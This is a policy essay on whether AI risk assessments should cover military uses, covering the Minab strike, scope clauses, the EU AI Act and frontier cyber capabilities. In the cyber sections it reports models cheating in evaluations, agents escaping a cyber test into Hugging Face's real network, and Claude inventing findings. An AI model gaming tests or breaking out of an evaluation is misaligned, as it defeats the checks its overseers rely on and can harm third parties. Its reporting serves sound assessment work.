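Civilian assessors learn partly from accidents. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials who said that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. More than 120 members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had selected the school as a target and whether a human had verified the target. In late March they were still waiting for an official explanation.

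Journalists have since published a partial account. The building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg report in which officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released the full investigation, and nothing published so far shows that software chose the school on its own.

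In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that some former officials blame human analysts, rather than AI, for overlooking changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. He adds that AI might have caught the mistake. Humans and AI could both be partly at fault, since an automated process can spread an old human error faster. Without the investigation, anyone who keeps a register of AI incidents has to guess whether Minab belongs in it.

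Some military failures do reach public records, but they arrive late and incomplete. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* is a register entry for a strike in which two men were killed and a farm worker lost his arm. The entry is based on an investigation that journalists published seven years after the strike. The US military had rejected the worker's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

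The same investigation looked for evidence that early military AI had protected civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found none. His companion article with the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn*, reaches the same conclusion about Somalia. American strikes and civilian deaths rose there after Maven arrived, although Bureau of AI notes that changes in policy also contributed. The figures can't establish that Maven caused the increase, but they show how little evidence outsiders have for assessing an army's claim that AI makes strikes more precise.

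When an assessment leaves out military uses, civilians lose more if their systems resemble military ones. In Minab, someone noticed an error, but the correction never reached the main database, and staff using fast software worked from the old entry. A hospital could make the same mistake with the record of a patient's allergy. A full public inquiry into Minab would help hospital managers, though they could learn much of the lesson from civilian cases. The loss is greater where soldiers and civilians use the same commercial model, because a military failure may be the first sign of a fault that civilians will meet later.

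### One model, many users

Roel Dobbe's critique of the Safety Report is relevant to the claim about shared faults. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, works on system safety, a branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system, including its people and procedures. In this tradition, no one can judge whether a component is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

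His examples show that a component's reliability doesn't determine whether the whole system is safe. Weather models often make mistakes, but flying is safe because forecasters update predictions with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. An accurate face-recognition system may work perfectly and still do grave harm if its owner wants to persecute a minority.

Dobbe objected that the 2025 Safety Report left users out of its definition of a system, which it described as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. He also complained that the report listed risks without considering how complete the list was or explaining how it was chosen. He acknowledged that the report recognised the need for system-safety methods, but regretted that its executive summary omitted this.

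Dobbe does not discuss military users, but his argument extends to them. The 2025 report lists market concentration and "single points of failure" among its systemic risks. If hospitals, banks and an army all rely on one model, that model is a single point of failure for all of them. An assessor who omits the army will underestimate how many users a fault in the model can reach and how the damage may spread between them.

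Suppose an update causes a popular model to misread dates in some documents. A hospital orders the wrong quantity of blood, and on the same day a military supply unit sends a convoy to the border a day early. If the neighbouring country mistakes the convoy for an attack, casualties may arrive at the hospital while its software is still misreading dates. An assessor who covered only civilian uses would record just the blood order, which looks like a minor fault.

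No published account of Minab describes a shared fault; the reports concern an old database entry. The case for shared faults rests mainly on soldiers and civilians using the same models. Payne's games hint that a similar problem could arise if rival governments took advice from the same model. The game Claude played against itself ended after 7 turns, while GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted all 40 and never went beyond nuclear signalling. One game per model proves little, but the results suggest that the choice of a shared model could matter to both sides.

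A system-safety approach can also make an assessment too broad. Every system is part of a larger one, so an assessor who followed every connection would never finish a report. It is reasonable to leave out whatever would not change the findings about the part under study. Whether military uses can be left out depends on how much they affect those findings.

### How much the omission could matter

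The numbers in this example are invented. AI could lead to a disaster through a purely civilian pathway, such as the failure of a payment network, with a 2% chance in an ordinary year and a 6% chance in a crisis year. One year in ten is a crisis. A separate military pathway adds an independent 1% chance every year. A civilian-only assessment based on ordinary years would report a 2% risk.

| What the assessor counts | Calculation | Chance per year |
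|---|---|---|
| Civilian pathway, ordinary years only | 2% | 2% |
| Civilian pathway, all years | (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 6%) | 2.4% |
| Civilian or military pathway, all years | 1 − (0.976 × 0.99) | about 3.4% |

The figure in the last line is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each disaster, 97.6% and 99%. The differences grow over ten years. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18% using the original 2%, about 22% using the corrected civilian figure, and about 29% using the total.

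The assessor's 2% is therefore wrong in two ways. It leaves out the military pathway, as a civilian mandate requires, and it understates the civilian pathway because the assessor has treated every year as ordinary.

To correct the civilian figure, the assessor needs to know how often crises occur and how much they raise the civilian risk. The second number, the crisis multiplier, is three here because 6% is three times 2%. If *p* is the risk in an ordinary year, *c* the share of crisis years and *m* the multiplier, the corrected risk is *p* × [1 + *c*(*m* − 1)]. With crises in 10% of years, that is 2% × 1.2, or 2.4%. A multiplier of one would leave the estimate at 2%, while a multiplier of ten would raise it to 3.8%, so a poor guess at the multiplier could change the estimate by more than the whole military pathway does.

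None of these inputs is a military secret. Historians can count past crises. Researchers can examine how civilian services coped during them, including under attack from state-linked hackers, and can test commercial models with and without a deadline. Payne's results would not provide the multiplier, because a nuclear game is no guide to payment networks, but a similar comparison using a civilian task might help. The assessor should also check whether the original estimate already includes crisis years. If it does, applying the multiplier would count them twice.

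The calculation treats the two pathways as independent, but they would not be if both relied on the same model. If they are independent, the chance of both disasters in the same year is 2.4% × 1%, or 0.024%. If every military disaster came from a fault that also caused a civilian one, that chance would rise to 1%, about 40 times higher. The chance of at least one disaster would fall from 3.4% to 2.4%, because every military disaster would coincide with a civilian one. An assessor who reported only the chance of at least one disaster would therefore miss the main danger of a shared fault, that rescuers would have to deal with both disasters at once.

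The UN Panel could probably use a crisis multiplier under its present mandate. It would treat a crisis as an outside condition, much as a bridge engineer allows for earthquakes, and would not need to assess any weapon or military unit. Some governments might still object to a chapter on wartime conditions. The 1% for the military pathway would be harder to estimate soundly, because the estimate would depend on failure records that armed forces rarely release.

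## The case for assessing capabilities whoever uses them

An assessor can estimate a crisis multiplier from history and from tests of commercial models, without any military records. A middle position on scope would apply that approach to the whole assessment. Assessors would measure what models can do and judge how those abilities affect international peace and security, but would leave weapons and military doctrine to other bodies. They would mostly test products that civilians can also buy, which would remove much of the worry about secrecy and competence.

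The nearest published version of this argument is *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It describes a gap between two sets of negotiations. Diplomats who drafted the Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military use was beyond their scope, while those who discussed autonomous weapons concentrated on AI developed for armies. Both groups could therefore miss a civilian model that an army later adapts.

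The three authors' main remedy is responsible innovation, which means looking for and reducing possible harms while a technology is still in development. They also want the UN Panel to regularly consider how AI affects international peace and security, but they do not propose a scope clause. They published the study three months after the Assembly limited the Panel to the non-military domain, so they presumably thought the Panel could discuss peace and security within that limit. Ovink works at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, but the views in the study are the authors' own.

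### SIPRI's definition and map

Boulanin and colleagues write that the US Office of Technology Assessment coined "dual-use" in the 1990s for technologies that could support weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. They also give a broader definition, in which a dual-use technology has a good or at least harmless primary purpose and a second, potentially harmful use that its developers did not intend.

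That last condition is a problem because it makes dual use depend on what the developer intended. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, says it opposes any combat use of its products, so a soldier who arms one is defying the manufacturer, while an officer who uses a chatbot that its developer sold to the army is not. The SIPRI study similarly defines misuse as a use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable. Under that definition, harm from a contract that both sides wanted would not count as misuse, though it could still count as an accident. An assessment that covers capabilities whoever uses them should therefore drop the developer's intentions from its definition of dual use.

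The study sorts risks along four dimensions:

- how the harm comes about: through misuse, by accident, or through AI's broader effects on society
- whether the AI is general-purpose or specialised
- whether the harm is political, digital or physical
- whether the risk is known or speculative

Its examples range from armed delivery drones to job losses that lead to unrest. None of the map's four dimensions depends on whether the user is a soldier, so it is a convenient starting point for the middle position.

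A group of invited experts also rated their concern about three kinds of misuse from 0 to 5. The maximum rating came from 14 of 15 experts for political misuse such as surveillance and persuasion, 9 of 15 for cyberattacks, and only 1 of 14 for physical attacks. The experts were therefore most worried about harms that need no weapon, and an assessment that left weapons out could still cover them. However, the group was small, and its ratings measure worry, which is a poor substitute for evidence of risk. The paper also notes a bias among experts. AI experts stressed the new things models could do, while specialists in an affected field compared these abilities with those of earlier technologies and gave more weight to an attacker's intentions, skills and money. A capability assessment written only by AI researchers could therefore easily exaggerate the risk.

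### Four ways to draw the line

A scope clause can separate military from civilian AI by user, purpose, target or capability. Separating by user excludes all use by armed forces, whatever the purpose. Separating by purpose excludes all use for military ends, whoever the user is. Separating by target excludes use against soldiers or military property but includes use against civilians. Separating by capability includes what a model can do but excludes what particular people do with it.

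The table uses a translation model as an example to show how far the results differ. "In" means that the assessment would cover the case. The last column gives the ability an assessor would test.

| Case | By user | By purpose | By target | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An army medic uses the model to question a sick villager | Out | In | In | Accuracy on medical terms and dialects |
| A private company translates intercepted radio messages for an army | In | Out | Out | Accuracy on noisy speech |
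| An army sends civilians a false evacuation order in their own language | Out | Out | In | Fluency in the style of official notices |
| A fraudster emails soldiers in their own language to steal their savings | In | In | Out | Fluency in personal letters |

Drawing the line by user is easiest, but it excludes the military medic and includes the private company that listens to enemy radio. Drawing it by purpose is closer to what most people mean by "military", but an assessor has to find out what the user wanted. Drawing it by target protects civilians, much as the law of war does when it distinguishes them from combatants. However, this is of little use for most translation, which has no target, and it excludes ordinary fraud when the victims are soldiers.

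If the scope of an assessment is set by capability, assessors do not have to classify users. But the assessment then does not cover someone's decision to send the false evacuation order, which is the worst feature of that example.

The second half of the middle position also requires assessors to consider users. To judge how fluent translation bears on peace and security, an assessor has to imagine someone using it to deceive. The assessor could describe that user as any organisation able to send messages to a whole town, without discussing a particular army or its plans. This would probably satisfy the wording of resolution 79/325, but a government that distrusts the Panel could still complain that everyone knows which organisations are meant.

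### Whether armies and civilians use the same models

Assessing capabilities regardless of who uses them is useful only if the models that civilians can test resemble the ones that armies use. In the United States, the two at least come from some of the same companies. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported contracts with Google, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) listed eight companies, while Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, listed seven, not including Oracle.

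The Pentagon also switches AI suppliers, much as a civilian customer might. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that about 90% of its classified work had moved from Anthropic's Claude to other models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on the Maven Smart System had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Staff also have an unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). An assessor who compares leading commercial models is therefore comparing products that the American military chooses between.

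But a military version can behave differently from the public one. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract records in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the phrase came from an earlier draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Either way, the Pentagon evidently wanted a model that would refuse less often.

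Some test results for the public version of a model don't carry over to a military version. If the public version refuses to help plan an ambush, evaluators learn little about a version whose developer has removed the refusal. They would learn more by testing the underlying ability with refusals switched off. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that companies let vetted outsiders test models without safety restrictions. They had independent evaluation in general in mind, but such tests would also give a better idea of what a military version could do. The tests would still miss any ability that a developer added by training the military version on classified data.

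Models that anyone can download are less of a problem, because an outsider can test the same files that an army starts from. Two of the companies in the May agreements, the chipmaker Nvidia and the startup Reflection, make such models, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

All these contracts are American, so the premise is well supported for the United States but remains an assumption for other countries. The SIPRI study reports that Ukraine's armed forces rely extensively on modified commercial technology, but its main example is drones, and a drone that follows a moving car is very different from a large language model. The Chinese and Russian armed forces may adapt commercial models, build their own or do both.

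### Developers' own limits

Developers have tried to set their own limits, mostly on what their models may be used for. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

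OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract but said that its technology would not be used for domestic mass surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes decisions automatically. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that legal experts doubt these commitments mean much unless the contract spells them out. Another company's agreement called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to a person familiar with it cited by Newsmax. Michael called such guardrails "negotiable".

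The courts have reached different results on the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designations relied on separate laws. In August a federal court in California struck down one as retaliation for the company's public statements. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

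Even the content of the rules is disputed. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael complaining that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two prohibitions in the court's account. An assessor who based the scope of an assessment on developers' rules would need a different scope for each company and would have to revise it after every negotiation.

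A developer also cannot easily check whether a customer on a classified network keeps to the agreed purposes. Hundreds of Google employees warned in a letter to their chief executive that harmful uses of classified systems might occur without their knowledge, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the people who built a model cannot see how an army uses it, an international panel has little chance of finding out.

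One part of the appeals court's reasoning supports the capability approach, though the judges were deciding a question of procurement law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, once it was deployed. But the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. When one company trains both the public and the government versions, research on how its training methods change a model's behaviour is relevant to both.

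### Two legal texts

European lawmakers faced a similar problem when they decided which AI to regulate. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, and the last phrase expressly rules out basing it on who the user is.

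Because of the word "exclusively", a translation model that a company sells to both hospitals and an army stays within the Act, though the army's military use of it does not. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, also interprets the Act as covering dual-use AI in its page *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the lawmakers' reasons. One is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Another is that public international law, which governs the use of lethal force, is a more appropriate framework for military AI. This is the argument from competence in legal form, and it concerns who should make the rules. The recital does not claim that military AI is too secret or too sensitive to study.

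Drawing lines by purpose still leaves some cases unclear. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to distinguish from public security, which it does not exclude. Police who use AI to translate a suspected terrorist group's messages could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, put a broader exclusion in its AI convention, which it opened for signature in 2024. Article 3 leaves out matters relating to national defence, without the word "exclusively" or any mention of purposes. The negotiators had little choice, because the organisation's founding statute already excludes national defence from its work. Under a separate exemption, states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those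 activities must still respect international law.

The AI Act and the convention would probably apply differently to the army medic's system. Treating a sick villager is not an exclusively military purpose, so the AI Act could cover the system. Under the convention, a government could argue that everything its army's medical service does relates to national defence.

Resolution 79/325 is closer to the convention because it also lacks the word "exclusively". If the Assembly added that word when it reviews the Panel's terms, models that civilians and armies share would clearly fall within the mandate, while missile guidance software would stay outside. Governments might accept this more easily in an assessment than in a law, because a study by the UN Panel does not oblige anyone to act, whereas the AI Act's scope determines who must comply.

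The AI Act's duties to test for systemic risk, as the Act defines it, depend on whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". EU law thus combines a purpose test for systems with a capability test for models, and a scope clause could do the same.

### What a capability test cannot see

The main objection to the middle position is that a model's abilities are only a small part of a military system. One American official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes at home with Claude would take four hours on government systems, where staff could not build AI agents or connect the portal to their inboxes. The comparison is rough because the home and office models differed, but the official's complaint was about the missing connections, and a test of the model alone would not have predicted the delay.

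The chain of command can matter even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two armies use the same translation model to search 10,000 intercepted messages a day for threats, and that ten of the messages announce a real attack. The model catches nine of the ten, but it also mistranslates 1% of the harmless messages as threats, producing about 100 false alarms a day.

| | Alerts that reach the commander | Real threats among them | Share that are real |
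|---|---|---|---|
| Army A passes on every alert | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| Army B has linguists check each alert and discard 95 false ones | 14 | 9 | 64% |

Commanders in army A may learn to ignore the alerts, or may react to an attack that nobody planned. A capability evaluation would produce the same two figures for both armies, with 90% of threats caught and 1% of harmless messages mistranslated.

Boulanin and colleagues describe weaknesses in the existing tests themselves. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. It does not show how deep the model's knowledge goes, and the score is misleading if the model saw the questions in training. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, so the result depends on their skill and imagination. When OpenAI tested early models this way, it looked for malicious software and misleading political content. Once the models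 were in use, it also found people using them to advertise dubious medical products and role-play racist fantasies. Testers who could not predict how the public would use a model are unlikely to predict how soldiers will use one on a classified network.

Many current evaluations measure how much a model would help a malicious actor, so their results depend on who that actor is and what they could already do. An army with its own engineers may gain less from the same model than a lone criminal would, or it may gain more because it has the staff to act on the model's output.

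Civilian evaluators will not test a narrow military system such as software that identifies enemy submarines by their sound, because civilians cannot buy it. Assessing capabilities regardless of who uses them would still not bring such software into the Safety Report or the UN Panel's report, since both concentrate on general-purpose AI.

Assessors can best answer the point about chains of command by publishing a conditional result. They can report the 1% error rate, show what follows if nobody checks the alerts, and leave each army to factor in its own procedures. Members of a national parliament could not run the test themselves, as an army could, but they could use the published figure to decide what to ask the defence ministry. Researchers could also study a civilian organisation with the same problem, such as an emergency call centre that uses the model to pick out urgent calls in foreign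 languages. Armies are seldom willing to show how their staff handle false alarms, but call centres may be.

The reply is weaker for narrow systems. Some have civilian counterparts, such as the drones sold to photographers and farmers that can recognise and follow people and objects. The SIPRI study reports that armed forces and other groups at war were quick to exploit these features. A civilian laboratory could measure how often such a drone loses its subject or follows the wrong person. But nothing on the civilian market closely resembles the software that steers an interceptor towards an incoming missile, so for systems of that kind the middle position depends entirely on some other body assessing them.

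## Cyber capabilities

The AI that finds flaws in an army's computers is largely the same AI that finds them in a hospital's, whereas the software that steers an interceptor has no close equivalent on the civilian market. An assessor can therefore measure cyber capability without studying any government. Cyber risk is harder to assess this way because it also depends on who attacks, how often they attack and how long flaws go unfixed, all of which states influence.

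### Who gains from a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend. Specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day if the program's maker does not yet know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Attackers and defenders do the same work until they find a vulnerability, when the attacker writes an exploit and the defender writes a patch to fix it.

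Once a flaw is found, the defender has more left to do than the attacker. The program's maker has to check that the patch breaks nothing else, and every owner has to install it, while an attacker needs only one owner who hasn't installed it. AI may also be better at finding flaws than at repairing them. TechInformed reports that AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43 in the August 2025 final of a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

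How quickly owners install patches can matter more than how quickly anyone finds the flaw. Suppose a software maker and an attacker discover the same flaw on the same day. The maker publishes a patch on day *v*, and the number of unpatched machines then halves every *h* days. On any later day *t*, the share of machines still exposed is 2<sup>−(*t* − *v*)/*h*</sup>.

| | Patch published | Unpatched machines halve every | Exploit ready | Machines exposed on that day |
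|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Day 10 | 7 days | Day 30 | 14% |
| AI helps only the attacker | Day 10 | 7 days | Day 5 | 100% |
| AI helps the attacker and the maker | Day 2 | 7 days | Day 5 | 74% |
| AI helps both, and owners install patches faster | Day 2 | 1 day | Day 5 | 12.5% |

In the third row, the maker publishes its patch three days before the attacker is ready, but most machines are still exposed because their owners install patches as slowly as before. A browser that updates itself may come close to the last row, but a hospital scanner will not if engineers can take it offline only twice a year.

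Early access to the best models can give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so that they could look for flaws in widely used software first. In September OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber tools of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and block it, even work unrelated to security. These measures may therefore slow defenders outside the chosen group without slowing attackers who use a different model.

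The head start may not last long. The AI Security Institute found that two models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A six-month lead does little for an owner who installs patches once a year. Theft of model weights, the learned numbers that encode a model's abilities, could shorten the lead further. Participants in an expert discussion summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) worried that AI companies protect these weights less well than the weights' strategic value warrants.

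Skill also affects who benefits. The 2026 Safety Report describes attacks in which people set the strategy, divide the work into tasks and step in when the model makes a mistake. A trained team does this better than a beginner, although beginners can now buy ready-made AI tools on underground markets. Attackers can usually try again when a tool fails, but defenders in sectors such as energy need tools they can rely on, and no standard method exists for checking the quality of AI security products.

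Governments can shift this balance without attacking anyone. If a military or intelligence unit finds a flaw and keeps it secret for later use, the maker doesn't know to patch it, and every machine with the flaw stays exposed. In 2017 the US government published its rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, but it classifies the flaws it keeps. An assessor who leaves states out will tend to assume, too optimistically, that the maker eventually learns of every flaw someone finds.

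### What recent tests show

In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

These tasks test one skill at a time, so the institute also built simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

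The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better, finishing "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. "Cooling Tower" focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

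Both networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results are good evidence about a small company with weak security, but little evidence about a bank or a defence ministry. The institute is now building networks with active defences.

The institute also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8 times in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies 5.9 times in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the institute can't yet tell whether they mark the start of a faster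 trend.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the test no longer shows where they would fail. The institute timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes models look weaker than they are. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on a single score.

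In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had explained in August that a model reaches this level if it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

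Because Astra can act on its own, the designation also triggers safeguards under OpenAI's framework when only the company's own staff use the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These include encrypting copies of the model and using monitors that can alert a person to stop it.

Outside tests support a large improvement more clearly than they support the label. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a separate assessment by OpenAI's experts, Astra produced a working exploit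 against the hardened core of an operating system within 12 hours. Both results can be right if the testers meant different things by "hardened". A shared definition of a well-defended system would help assessors more than another score would.

OpenAI's threshold depends on how strong the target is and how much help the model needs, so it applies equally to a criminal and an army. This makes it a convenient starting point for a non-military assessment, but each company sets its own threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that all the industry body's member firms treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that thresholds for them are difficult to set and test.

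It would also be hard to exclude cyber weapons from an assessment by excluding a type of model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute thinks cyber skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company that improves a programming assistant may therefore also make it more capable of cyber attacks.

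### How two assessments describe attackers

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered the cyber capabilities of frontier models in a long box in its July 2026 report. On CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real programs, the best preview models of 2026 succeeded at 83.1% of 1,507 tasks. The previous generation scored 66.6%, and the best score a year earlier was 22.6%. Discovering a flaw is different from reproducing a known one, so the box also lists discoveries, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video software that automated tests had missed five million times.

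Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to the same box. The Panel calls this a 1,000% surge in the rate of discovery, although its own figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%. The figures also count repairs rather than discoveries, so they show a defender gaining from AI. A volunteer who maintains a small program without Firefox's professional security engineers might receive as many reports and fix very few. Some of the April repairs may even have closed flaws that a government was saving for later use, though outsiders could not tell.

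The box discusses attackers and defenders in general and warns of software flaws falling into "the wrong hands", but names no state as an attacker. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel argues that the outcome will depend partly on how widely defenders, especially those who protect critical infrastructure, adopt AI.

The Panel's statement of its mandate excludes chemical and biological misuse in the military domain but does not mention cyber. The Panel gives no reason for this. It may have thought that its general exclusion of military applications already covered cyber operations by armed forces, or it may have considered cyber too hard to divide into military and civilian uses. Because the statement does not specifically exclude cyber, the Panel has some room to discuss state-linked attacks on civilians in its next report, but a government that dislikes the result could still object.

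The Safety Report has no such mandate, and section 2.1.3 of its 2026 edition does discuss state-linked attackers. It finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. A table shows how several kinds of threat changed between 2024 and 2025 and how likely it is that AI contributed. AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, for example, but seems to have been a minor factor in the theft of data and passwords.

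The assessment relied on published reports, many of them from AI developers and security companies, and required no military secrets. It could not determine whether AI had increased the overall number or severity of attacks, because better detection might explain part of the rise. Some of its findings are also out of date. It considered evidence published before December 2025, when nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have been such an attack.

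### Three cases

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, people stepped in for important decisions, and the group broke into a few of its targets. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic published little of the evidence behind its attribution, so outsiders could not check it.

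The second case is a routine one, in which an army uses a commercial model to find and repair flaws in its own networks.

In the third incident, on 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No hostile state or criminal was involved. The incident revealed vulnerabilities that OpenAI then addressed with strict controls on training and evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident alongside Astra's abilities as a reason for stronger safeguards, though OpenAI had made clear that Astra took no part in the attack.

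The table shows how each case is classified when a scope clause separates military from civilian AI by user, purpose, target or capability. The last column lists what an assessor would test.

| Case | By user | By purpose | By target | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 spies on companies and agencies | Unclear | Probably in | In | How much of an intrusion a model can complete alone |
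| An army repairs its own networks | Out | Out | Unclear | How well a model finds and repairs flaws |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | In | In | In | Whether agents can escape a test and enter a real network |

For GTG-1002, a clause based on the user would depend on whether the group belonged to the armed forces, a civilian intelligence service or a contractor, which Anthropic's attribution to a state does not establish. The purpose is a little clearer, since spying on a bank is not obviously military, but documents from a chemical manufacturer could end up with an army. The target is the easiest to establish because the victims know what kind of organisation they are.

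The army's repairs fall outside the assessment whether its scope is set by user or by purpose, and judging by target would not bring them in, because the army is not attacking anyone. Yet many of the flaws will be in commercial software that civilians also use, and if the army reports them, everyone gets the patch. Military and intelligence bodies do a lot of this work. DARPA's contest aimed to protect civilian software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses and works with the AI Security Institute, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. An assessment that excluded such work because of who did it would lose evidence about defence and could make attackers look stronger than they are.

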